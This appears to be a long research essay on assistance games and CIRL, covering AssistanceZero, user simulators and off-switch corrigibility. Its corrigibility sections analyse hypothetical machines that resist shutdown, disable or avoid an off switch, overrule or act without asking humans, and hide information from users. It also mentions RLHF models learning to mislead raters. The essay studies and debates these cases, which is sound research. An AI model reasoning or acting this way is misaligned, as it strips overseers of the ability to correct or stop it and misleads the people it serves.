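In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared how bad two errors are: treating someone who is simply doing the task as a teacher, and treating a teacher as someone who is simply doing the task. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and at first it treats both answers as equally likely. If grass is allowed, a person who knows this but isn't teaching walks on the grass half the time and on the pavement otherwise, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees a person take the pavement, it becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden if it expects no teaching. A pragmatic robot, which expects teaching, becomes certain, and it is wrong if the person knew grass was allowed and simply preferred the pavement.

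Milli and Dragan proved that this holds in any game with a shared reward. Write U(human, robot) for the score of a pair, and call a player literal if they ignore teaching. Then:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The first step holds because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human. The second holds by the assumption that teaching a literal robot never lowers the score. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. So a pragmatic robot with a literal human can never do better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human.

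Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people on a grid with three colours of tile, each of which was either safe or cost two points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their demonstration. The robot had to work out which colours were safe. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot's model of teaching was among the best in cognitive science, and its settings came from human data. They suspect that it failed because people vary in how much they teach.

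They also found that a human model can predict people's actions more accurately and still make the robot worse at inferring the goal. This makes the second cost hard to estimate in advance, because a developer can measure how well a model predicts actions but has to test the assistant trained on it with people to find out whether it works well.

For a chatbot, the human model is a user simulator, a program that plays the user during training or testing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained several small language models in the same way except for the simulator. Each simulated user had an intent hidden from the assistant, and other language models, given this intent, scored the conversation. In a study with 283 participants, training against a language model told to role-play a user brought no measurable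 benefit, with people preferring the resulting assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time. Training against a simulator fitted to real users' messages raised the figure to 58%.

When the simulator had learned from real messages, making it larger raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 68% to 75%. A larger role-playing model without that human data did not help on a benchmark built from real requests.

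Two other comparisons suggest what role-playing models get wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators volunteered more information at the start, complained less when things went wrong and often gave higher ratings. An assistant trained with these simulators gets little practice with vague or annoyed users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user. The simulated users also matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English less closely than they matched other participants.

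No human model is exact, so a fair test should give the assistant a partner that differs from the one it expects. In their work on clarifying questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a different user model from the one that ran the test conversations.

### A Minecraft game with 10^400 goals

*AssistanceZero* addressed both problems in one system. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting a particular kind of gemstone. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, in which a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Both players can move, place blocks and break them, but they cannot talk to each other. Each player has over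 20,000 actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment.

The reward is progress towards the plan, measured by how many blocks someone would still have to place or break. A correct action earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. The plans come from a collection of houses that people built in Minecraft, and the tests used houses the assistant had not seen in training. The assistant can help in some ways while knowing little about the plan. For instance, it can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it. To help with decorations, it needs a much better idea of what the person wants.

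With the human model fixed, Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from rewards. PPO easily learned to build a house when given the plan, but the assistants it trained without the plan were almost useless.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
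| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

They think PPO failed because it had to learn to guess the plan and act on its guesses at the same time, from a very noisy signal. The shared reward also depends on the human's actions, which the assistant barely controls. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places are wrong, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to stop building.

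The best PPO version was also helped by a reward that counted only its own blocks, which meant it was no longer playing an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues noted that such a reward could be dangerous, because an assistant could gain by doing the work itself and stopping the person from building.

### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero separates making predictions from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of each move. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden goal, so the network has to predict them. The network takes the history of play as input and has four outputs, called heads.

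| Head | What it predicts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How promising each assistant action is | The actions that the search favoured |
| Value | The total reward still to come | The reward that followed |
| Reward parameters | The type of block the plan has at each position | The true plan |
| Human action | What the person will do next | What the person did |

The reward-parameter head represents the assistant's belief. No computer could store a probability for each of 10^400 houses, so the network gives ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers in all. This leaves out some information, such as whether two walls are likely to match, but little of it matters for the next block, because that block's reward depends only on what belongs in its position. If the network is 70% sure that a position should hold stone, placing stone there earns 0.7 ×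 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 points on average. At 40%, placing stone would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait.

To choose an action, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many imagined futures:

1. From the current situation, pick the assistant action with the highest value of Q + cP√N / (1 + n). Q is the average result of that action so far, P is the policy head's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all actions together. The constant c controls how readily the search explores.
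2. Draw a human action from the human-action head and work out the new state. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted plan.
3. Repeat until the search reaches a situation it has not seen before, then use the value head to estimate the rest.
4. Pass the result back up the tree and update the averages.

The search did this 100 times for each move in training, and the assistant then favoured the actions the search had tried most often. Unlike reward learning, the search can take into account what the assistant may learn about the plan from later human actions.

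Training minimises a weighted sum of five errors, averaged over the steps of play:

L = w₁ KL(search, policy) + w₂ (predicted value − actual value)² − w₃ log p(θ) + w₄ KL(new belief, old belief) − w₅ log p(human action)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the logarithms penalise the network for giving low probability to the true plan or to what the person did. The term with w₄ keeps the belief close to what it was when the program first recorded that moment of play. Without this term, the network fitted too closely to the houses it had seen last, and the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18% in a smaller test. Removing the network's memory of earlier moves reduced the share to zero.

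The search mattered mainly for training the policy. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched it off after training and used the policy head alone to choose actions, the assistant did just as well, so the better results didn't come from extra computation during the test.

The training requires the user's true goal, which no developer has for a real user. The program used the true plan of every training house to calculate the reward and to correct its belief about that plan.

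### Eighteen episodes of human play

Laidlaw and colleagues had very little data for modelling the human, only 18 recorded episodes of five people building houses. The people built alone in half of the episodes, and in the other half an experienced player helped them without seeing the plan. From these recordings and the game's reward, the researchers made eight human models of three kinds. Two were designed only to score well, as a near-perfect player would. Three imitated the recordings. The last three used piKL, a method that combines imitation with search to favour actions that are both human-like and useful.

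The table compares the best model of each kind, along with the second reward-seeking model. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probability to what people did.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Seeking reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
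| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based models built far too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation models predicted individual actions best, but small errors built up and they fell well behind human builders. The piKL model predicted actions nearly as accurately as the imitation models and built at about the same speed as people.

The researchers then trained an assistant with each model as its partner and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the reward-seeking models did worst. The model that predicted single actions most accurately was not the best training partner, much as Milli and Dragan would have expected. It is encouraging that 18 episodes were enough, but building a house from a fixed plan is a narrow activity, and a model of what people might say to a chatbot would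 have to cover far more.

### The human study and the missing comparison

For the final comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained two other assistants. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated episodes, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing programs. The second was a version of the first, trained further to imitate the experienced human helper, as labs train a chatbot on example answers before collecting ratings. They tried 540 combinations of settings to give the imitator a fair chance. With the piKL model as the builder, the imitator built 2.9% of the house and saved about four of the builder's 245 actions, while AssistanceZero built 26% and saved 66.

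Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. Nobody told them which helper was which. They rated the helpers out of 5:

- the imitator, 1.7
- AssistanceZero, 3.1
- the human expert, 4.0

People also needed significantly fewer actions to finish the house with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, which follows from treating the broken block as evidence about the plan.

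The study shows that a neural network can play a complex assistance game well enough to help real people, which no earlier work had shown. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant on human ratings, so the study doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF. One reason they gave for leaving this out is that RLHF usually treats the machine as the only agent, whereas in an assistance game a person is acting too. Another is that raters of language models usually compare two versions of a single response, and the equivalent in Minecraft would be a single move. More than half of the assistant's moves are steps from one place to another, and nobody could judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They added that imitation alone often brings a language model close to the results of RLHF.

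These are good reasons not to copy a chatbot's training exactly, but people in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues compared short clips of behaviour rather than single moves, and raters could probably judge half a minute of building the same way. The imitator was also a weak baseline, because it learned from only nine episodes of expert help, while AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps with the correct plan available for every one. Some of the gap in the ratings may come from the amount of practice, and a baseline that practised against the same simulated builder would be a better test of the game itself.

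### Guarantees for simpler games

AssistanceZero works in practice, but nobody has proved how close it comes to the best possible assistant. Two papers from 2026 give such proofs for simpler games.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game played in self-contained rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both then see the reward. The preference can change between rounds. This assistant has an advantage over the one in CIRL because it sees its reward, but it still cannot tell what any other response would have earned.

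With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, even this game has 5^10 × 5^5, or about 30 billion, policy pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found a shortcut by treating the assistant's policy as a menu, where each item is a human action paired with the assistant's fixed response. A person chooses the best item for their preference. Adding an item to a long menu never improves it more than adding the same item to a shorter version of that menu. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and they already had efficient methods for problems that have it.

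These methods guarantee the players at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, apart from a shortfall while they learn. Halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. That limit applies to the worst case, so many games may allow a better result.

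The assistant can use a fairly ordinary learning algorithm, but the guarantee holds only if the human runs one that plans for both players and seldom changes strategy, which no real user does. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed in advance, so nothing the assistant does can affect what the person wants next.

The result is even harder to apply to a language model. The running time is reasonable relative to the number of possible actions, but each message a chatbot could send is a separate action, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the case of a long interaction about one unchanging preference, which most people would expect an assistant to handle.

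Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do cover games with many steps. Their single pass of reasoning about a teaching human gives an optimal policy pair under three conditions. Every goal must have an action that signals it and no other goal. The pair must be able to use these signals and still score as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The human must also be perfectly rational in the limit. Their algorithm checks the first two conditions before it returns an answer. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, so it takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

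The first condition requires at least as many human actions as goals, which rules out most large games. In Minecraft, a builder has about 20,000 actions and 10^400 possible houses, so no single move could identify the plan. The paper's block-building task has only two goals and two actions. A typed request conveys much more information than placing a block, and one sentence can often identify a goal well enough. But the algorithm needs a complete list of goals and actions, which nobody could write for a chatbot.

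The condition on rationality is hard to meet even with two blocks. Suppose the robot starts 99% sure that the human wants the L shape. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. With the setting that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use for the naive robot, a human who wants the L expects to gain only about 0.02 points by placing the next block on top instead of at the side. The pragmatic robot relies on the human always noticing that difference.

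### How much the cost explains

When OpenAI and DeepMind settled on RLHF, the difficulty of solving the assistance game was enough on its own to rule it out. In 2018 the best exact method could only solve games involving a few recipes. No one could represent a belief about everything a chatbot's user might want, or write a program that simulated such a user convincingly. RLHF needed only enough human comparisons to fit a reward model.

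The complexity results explain less of the labs' neglect than they seem to, because they concern exact solutions or worst-case guarantees, and labs need neither. AlphaZero became the strongest Go player in the world without solving Go. Labs also train language models on long tasks with incomplete information, which are POMDPs. Theoretical hardness probably contributed to the neglect indirectly, by keeping academic researchers on tiny examples for nine years. A lab that looked at the field in 2022 would have found good arguments, but only small demonstrations such as robots making sandwiches.

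Since then, computing requirements have become much less of an obstacle. Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero at the University of California, Berkeley, and in the human study it could search in real time on a single older gaming graphics card. Suh and colleagues, also at Berkeley, trained language models against users with hidden intents. Frontier labs have far more computing power than either group, and they already run reinforcement learning over long interactions. They also had chances to notice the work. ICML published the papers by Malik, Laidlaw and Ananthakrishnan and their colleagues, though it turned down Chan's paper on people who are still learning what they like.

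The human model is still hard to build, but it is least hard for the companies that run chatbots. They have far more records of real conversations than any university, though they can use them only as users have agreed. They cannot get the user's true goal from those records, and a simulator that behaves like a person can still be wrong about what would have satisfied one. Checking that requires repeated studies with real people, which take longer than running a benchmark.

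Cost therefore explains most of the neglect up to about 2022 and a shrinking part of it since. A lab will pay for an expensive method if it produces a clearly better product. For assistance games, the evidence so far consists of a Minecraft assistant that was never compared with one trained on human ratings, and a gain of a few percentage points for small chatbots. A company with a working training process would want to see the two methods compared directly before switching.

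## Whether uncertainty about the goal keeps a machine correctable

Supporters of assistance games hoped the approach would make machines safer as well as more helpful. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it, because their decision to stop it is evidence about what they want. Since 2017 critics have argued that this reason weakens as the machine learns, and that it fails when the machine has the wrong idea of what people might want. If they are right, labs had less to gain from assistance games than the inventors suggested.

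### The off-switch game

When Russell warned other AI researchers about advanced AI, they often replied that people could simply turn a dangerous machine off. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he and his colleagues wrote a paper partly to answer this. They argued that a machine with a fixed goal usually can't achieve it while switched off, so it has an incentive to disable the switch even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

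*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a small assistance game with one decision. A robot is considering an action, and only the human knows U, the action's value to them. The robot can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off.

| Robot's choice | Result if the human would allow the action | Result if the human would press the switch |
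|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting produces the larger of U and 0. Acting produces U and switching off produces 0, so neither can beat waiting. Since this holds for every value of U, it also holds on average for any belief the robot might have. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

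The proof depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would produce a mixture of U and 0, and the robot could do at least as well by picking whichever it expected to be larger. In a 2015 paper on corrigibility, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make a machine with a given goal accept shutdown, but the best they achieved was a machine indifferent to being shut down. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot has a reason to keep the switch working.

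Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a rational human stops the action whenever it is bad.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

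0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

This is more than 1.2 as long as e is below 4.8/10.8, or about 0.44, so the robot should let the human decide even if the human is wrong 40% of the time.

If the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 8.9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.1e. The limit on e falls to 0.6/10.1, or about 0.06. At 99% certainty, the limit is about 0.012. The robot has less to gain from waiting, even though the human judges the action as well as before.

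A robot that is 95% sure an action is good would want to ignore a "no" from a human who errs 10% of the time. The "no" would lower the probability that the action is good to 68%, and acting would still be worth about 2.9 points on average. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a machine can value finding out what someone thinks and still refuse to let them decide. In his example, an assistant is 90% sure its owner would like an expensive hotel, and the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to the owner. The assistant should book without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. The limit is this low because a bad booking would do little harm. An answer could mislead because of a noisy connection, a lie or self-deception.

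Neth also doubts that every machine would want the information. The theorem assumes the machine maximises average value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information because the information might mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, and a machine with any doubt about its own updating will be better off refusing free information in some situations. Neth does not estimate how common those situations would be.

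Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that human error mattered. In their model of it, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the probability that the human allows the action is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where here e is the mathematical constant and β measures irrationality. With β at 5, the human would wrongly stop the +10 action 12% of the time and wrongly allow the −12 action 8% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is:

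Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term rises with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good sense. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides were random. The researchers give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not defer to the child by offering an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

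A designer could try to keep the robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

As in the block-building task, even a human who makes no mistakes may be unable to correct a robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this can happen when every action that suits the true goal also suits a wrong one. The clearest move in their task only doubles the odds of the right shape, so a naive robot that starts 99% sure of the wrong shape is still 98% sure afterwards.

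### More than one decision

The original game ends after one decision, so a robot that accepts shutdown gives up no future rounds. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that the first action is bad, but the second might be good, and 99 rounds remain. Its best policy is to stay on, do nothing for now, and then propose the second action.

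They repair this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". A human who thinks the second action might be worthwhile would say "wait", so "shut down" now means the human thinks nothing else is worth trying. But longer games involve longer plans, which people judge less accurately. Asking about one small step at a time would help, but a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be annoying to use. Once the burden of answering questions is taken into account, the best robot will sometimes act without asking.

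Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that when their robots fail, they mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human has just rejected. This is good behavior in a household robot but less reassuring in a powerful system, which could use the pause to make itself harder to stop.

### Fully updated deference

In the worked example, the robot would at first defer to a human with an error rate of up to 44%, but after learning more about the goal it would accept only up to 6%. A machine that had learned all it could would have almost no reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach. The objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk.

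The argument adds an option that the off-switch game leaves out:

1. The machine is unsure of the goal and thinks people know more about it. It would rather shut down and leave things to them than act on its current guess.
2. It also thinks that it could learn what they know by observing them.
3. Staying on, learning as much as possible and then acting would be better than either.
4. It therefore has a reason to avoid being shut down now, while it is still uncertain.

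Suppose the machine thinks people want either paperclips or staples, with equal probability. Making the right one is worth 100, making half of each is worth 50, and people working without the machine would achieve 60. If those are the only options, the machine accepts shutdown, because 60 is more than 50. But if it can find out which one people want at a loss of 5, staying on is worth 95, so it will resist shutdown.

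Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't keep the machine correctable. If the machine thinks people's behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, it has no reason to defer to them, and if it thinks otherwise, it can learn from what they do. Any uncertainty left at the end has no further effect, because the machine acts on the average over the goals it still considers possible, much as the robot does in the office-supplies game.

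Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized a version of this problem in 2016. They called it an important limitation of their model that the robot got information only from the human's press of the switch. With other sources, they said, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it could and then decide whether to act.

Shah accepts that an assistant would sometimes refuse to be switched off, but he doesn't think this is a fault in itself. He compares it to parents who care about their toddler and don't kill themselves when the toddler, in a rage, wishes they were dead. He also thinks people distrust machines with a fixed goal because they expect the goal to be wrong, whereas an assistant would take great care to get it right. An assistant with billions of years in which to act could reasonably spend a thousand of them learning a single bit of information, provided there was more than a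 one in a million chance that the answer would double the value of the result.

This is a strong reply to the worry that the machine would stop learning too soon. It doesn't help if the machine is learning towards the wrong answer, and Shah makes an explicit exception for errors in the machine's starting assumptions. The critics think such errors are almost certain.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky on this point. In the article's example, a machine is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It asks people their favourite colour, is told red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Russell objected that nobody should build a machine that gives every other goal a probability of zero. He argued that a machine with a sensible prior would act cautiously,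 ask permission and keep observing. He also asked what was wrong with a machine continuing to observe if that was guaranteed to be harmless, and said that if it wasn't, the machine would have a reason to ask first.

Yudkowsky replied that the machine can stop learning before it is certain of its goal. It stops when it expects no further evidence worth gathering, and it can predict this and protect itself beforehand. He thought any learning rule that people currently know how to write down would leave the machine with a goal far from human values. He agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, so looking for one is progress. But he thought a machine would not let people switch it off if its rule were faulty, and would never need to be switched off if the rule were perfect.

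The article concludes that the two men disagree about whether the machine could end up misunderstanding what humans want in a way that nobody could correct. That seems right, and their disagreement about the off switch mostly follows from this one.

Christiano takes a position between them. He thinks fully updated deference is a good argument that uncertainty can't replace the hard work of designing a learning process that ends up with the right goal. Many researchers want correctable machines precisely so that they don't have to solve that problem first. But he sees room for optimism if learning won't end for a long time, or if people need the method only as a stopgap. He understood Russell to believe that cognitive science might keep up with AI well enough for machines to act safely on the best current account of human values. Christiano was not convinced that uncertainty about rewards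 addressed the main dangers, since it is fairly obvious that people do not want machines to murder them.

### Errors in the machine's assumptions

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error could remove a robot's incentive to accept shutdown. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and advises the robot. In 10% of cases, a programmer has put a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot counts the −50 outcome as +54.

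The faulty robot expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it believes about the human's goal and whatever the human advises. This leads to disaster in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Even with perfect advice, the average result of the whole game is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05.

An off switch makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot sees no reason to. If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey, the human can advise the safe action and press the switch whenever the robot ignores the advice, which raises the average result to 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works, it will, and the average becomes negative again.

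Carey tried two further repairs. The first gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, which makes it accept the switch, but it then shuts down even when it is working properly. The second gives it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward.

The 10% error rate is invented, and testing might catch a sign error this simple. It is harder to dismiss Carey's broader point that an off switch should not depend on the prior, the reward function and the human model all being right, because people need it most when something else has gone wrong. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. He thought such a system could quite feasibly be described within CIRL, so his argument is against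 relying on uncertainty alone. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to keep machines correctable in another way, by constructing goals that give a machine no incentive to avoid having them changed.

Hadfield-Menell had already started studying such errors with Smitha Milli and others. In their game, which he described to Filan, a human recommends one of ten actions each round, and the robot can obey or do something else. When the robot's model included everything the human cared about, overruling the human's mistakes produced better results than strict obedience. When important features were missing, the robot could become confidently wrong and might even disobey in the first round. Irrelevant features did little harm, because the robot learned to ignore them.

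Designers could realistically leave out a feature that matters. Hadfield-Menell's example is a social network that measures how much people use the site but not how much they regret using it. He concluded that a machine should obey for a long initial period unless its designers are confident that they have identified what matters, as they might be for a driverless car. In that case, the machine can weigh whether to obey.

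Milli and colleagues also proposed a test in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps, then acts on its own judgement only if its model has predicted the human's instructions well. Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still act badly. It can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. Its predictions are perfect while the human chooses the good one every time, but once free to act, it always does the bad one.

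### When the machine knows more than the human

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

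| Human's system | Running old code | Running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes runs code without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

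Telling the human everything the assistant knows would solve the problem, because the assistant could then always defer. But Garber and colleagues found games in which giving the human more information, or the assistant less, made the best assistant defer less often. Adding a limited way for the two to communicate could have the same effect.

An off switch is also of little use to someone who misunderstands what the machine is doing. As in the earlier examples, an assistant with the right goal may still hide information from its user. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always some optimal pair of policies that avoids this in one sense, but the user has to know the assistant's rule. For example, a user who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible software from a list learns more from the shortened list than from the full one.

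They also measured the trade-off in a simple shopping game, in which each product has one quality that only the human can see and one that only the assistant can see. The assistant can steer the human away from a bad product by hiding the human's information about it, but this destroys information the human could have used. The more information only the assistant had, the more it gained by hiding information from the human. This is worrying because people expect future systems to know far more than their users.

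### Safety margins

All these objections matter more if small errors lead to very bad results, and Shah counts this risk as a real drawback of assistance games. A slightly wrong model of the human might produce a slightly wrong reward function, and a powerful machine that maximised it might cause a catastrophe. He agrees that the margin for error is narrower if the machine won't let people turn it off. If the narrow margin were the only drawback, he would still want a large part of the field to work on assistance games while others looked for methods with wider margins.

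Shah is not sure that the margin is as narrow as critics fear. He argues that a machine would have overwhelming evidence that people do not want to be murdered, and that it is hard to think of a small error in the human model that would outweigh it. Critics answer that everyday actions give little evidence about the distant futures a powerful machine might bring about. They note that the usual human model assumes people tend to choose actions with better results, yet nobody spends today writing a short program that would create a utopia, however much they would like one. Shah replies that a realistic machine would also learn from what people say, including which futures they would hate.

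Russell has argued that a machine whose goal was 0.1% off could still give people 99.9% of what they wanted, far more than they could achieve unaided. That is true if the 0.1% refers to the value of the final result, but an equally small error in the machine's assumptions could have a much larger effect, as Carey's misplaced sign does. Nobody has tested how such errors grow in a system powerful enough to matter, so this part of the debate rests on examples and intuition. The evidence on models of people is discouraging, since even simulated chatbot users differ from real ones in ways that affect training.

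Shah's broadest reply is that critics expect too much of assistance games, which he calls "math poetry about what we want." They describe how a good assistant would behave if its designers had specified the possible goals and the human model correctly, but not how to specify either. Christiano likewise suggests that it may be fairer to compare CIRL with other ways of stating the alignment problem than with proposed solutions. On this view, much of the criticism no longer applies, but labs also have less reason to train anything with the theory.

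### Whether the objections put the labs off

RLHF has a version of nearly every fault described above.

| Problem | In an assistance game | In RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence about the goal | Grows as the machine learns, which weakens the reason to defer | The reward model gives one score, so training treats the goal as known |
| Wrong assumptions | A bad prior or human model | A reward model that misjudges unfamiliar outputs, or raters who make mistakes |
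| Hidden information | The machine may hide things because it expects the human to benefit | The machine may hide errors to get a better rating |
| Accepting shutdown | Follows from the goal under strict conditions | Follows only if training happened to reward it |

The last row matters most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of what the human wants has a reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. A machine that maximised a fixed reward model would have that certainty from the start. The problem with hidden information also arises in practice with RLHF, since Emmons and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. A lab that rejected assistance games for these reasons should have rejected RLHF too.

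Developers can correct a chatbot trained with RLHF by collecting new ratings and retraining it, and they can turn off the computers it runs on, whether or not the chatbot agrees. This is close to the hard-wired switch in Carey's example, and it works as long as the system can't get around it. It gives RLHF no advantage, because developers could do the same to a chatbot that had learned by playing an assistance game. The objections apply to machines that can resist their developers, which the chatbots of 2022 could not do.

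There is little sign that the people who chose RLHF considered these arguments. Among the reasons in the labs' early papers, only DeepMind's 2018 complaint about CIRL's prior resembles them, and it is a milder form of the worry about wrong assumptions. The DeepMind researchers still hoped to build agents that would defer to people when uncertain.

Two people with senior roles in the labs' safety work considered the objections, but neither gives them as the reason he chose his method. Shah thinks most of the usual reasons for scepticism about CIRL are bad, and he works on other things because of his argument about learned programs. Christiano takes fully updated deference more seriously, but the comments where he does so came years after his 2017 experiments with human feedback.

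The objections probably had more effect outside the labs. One defender of the approach reported that almost none of the alignment researchers he knew thought it promising, and that they most often cited fully updated deference as the reason. Those researchers might otherwise have extended the model, tested it or argued for it inside companies. The objections also weakened the approach's main selling point, the prospect of a proof that a machine would accept correction. RLHF never came with such a proof, so the difficulty of producing one did not weaken the case for using it.

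## Assistance games for language-model assistants

A conversation with a chatbot resembles an assistance game. The user knows what they want, the chatbot has to find out, and the conversation goes well if the user gets it. Laidlaw and colleagues ended their Minecraft paper by outlining how developers could train language models with assistance games instead of RLHF. They left the experiment to future work, but other researchers have since tried most parts of the proposal.

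### The proposed recipe

| Part of the game | In a conversation |
|---|---|
| State | All the messages so far |
| Actions | Messages, which the user and the assistant send in turn until the user ends the conversation |
| Reward parameters, θ | A written description of a task, which the assistant never sees |
| Human model | A language model told to act as someone who wants that task done, perhaps with further training on real chats |
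| Reward | The verdict of another language model, which reads the description and decides whether the conversation completed the task |

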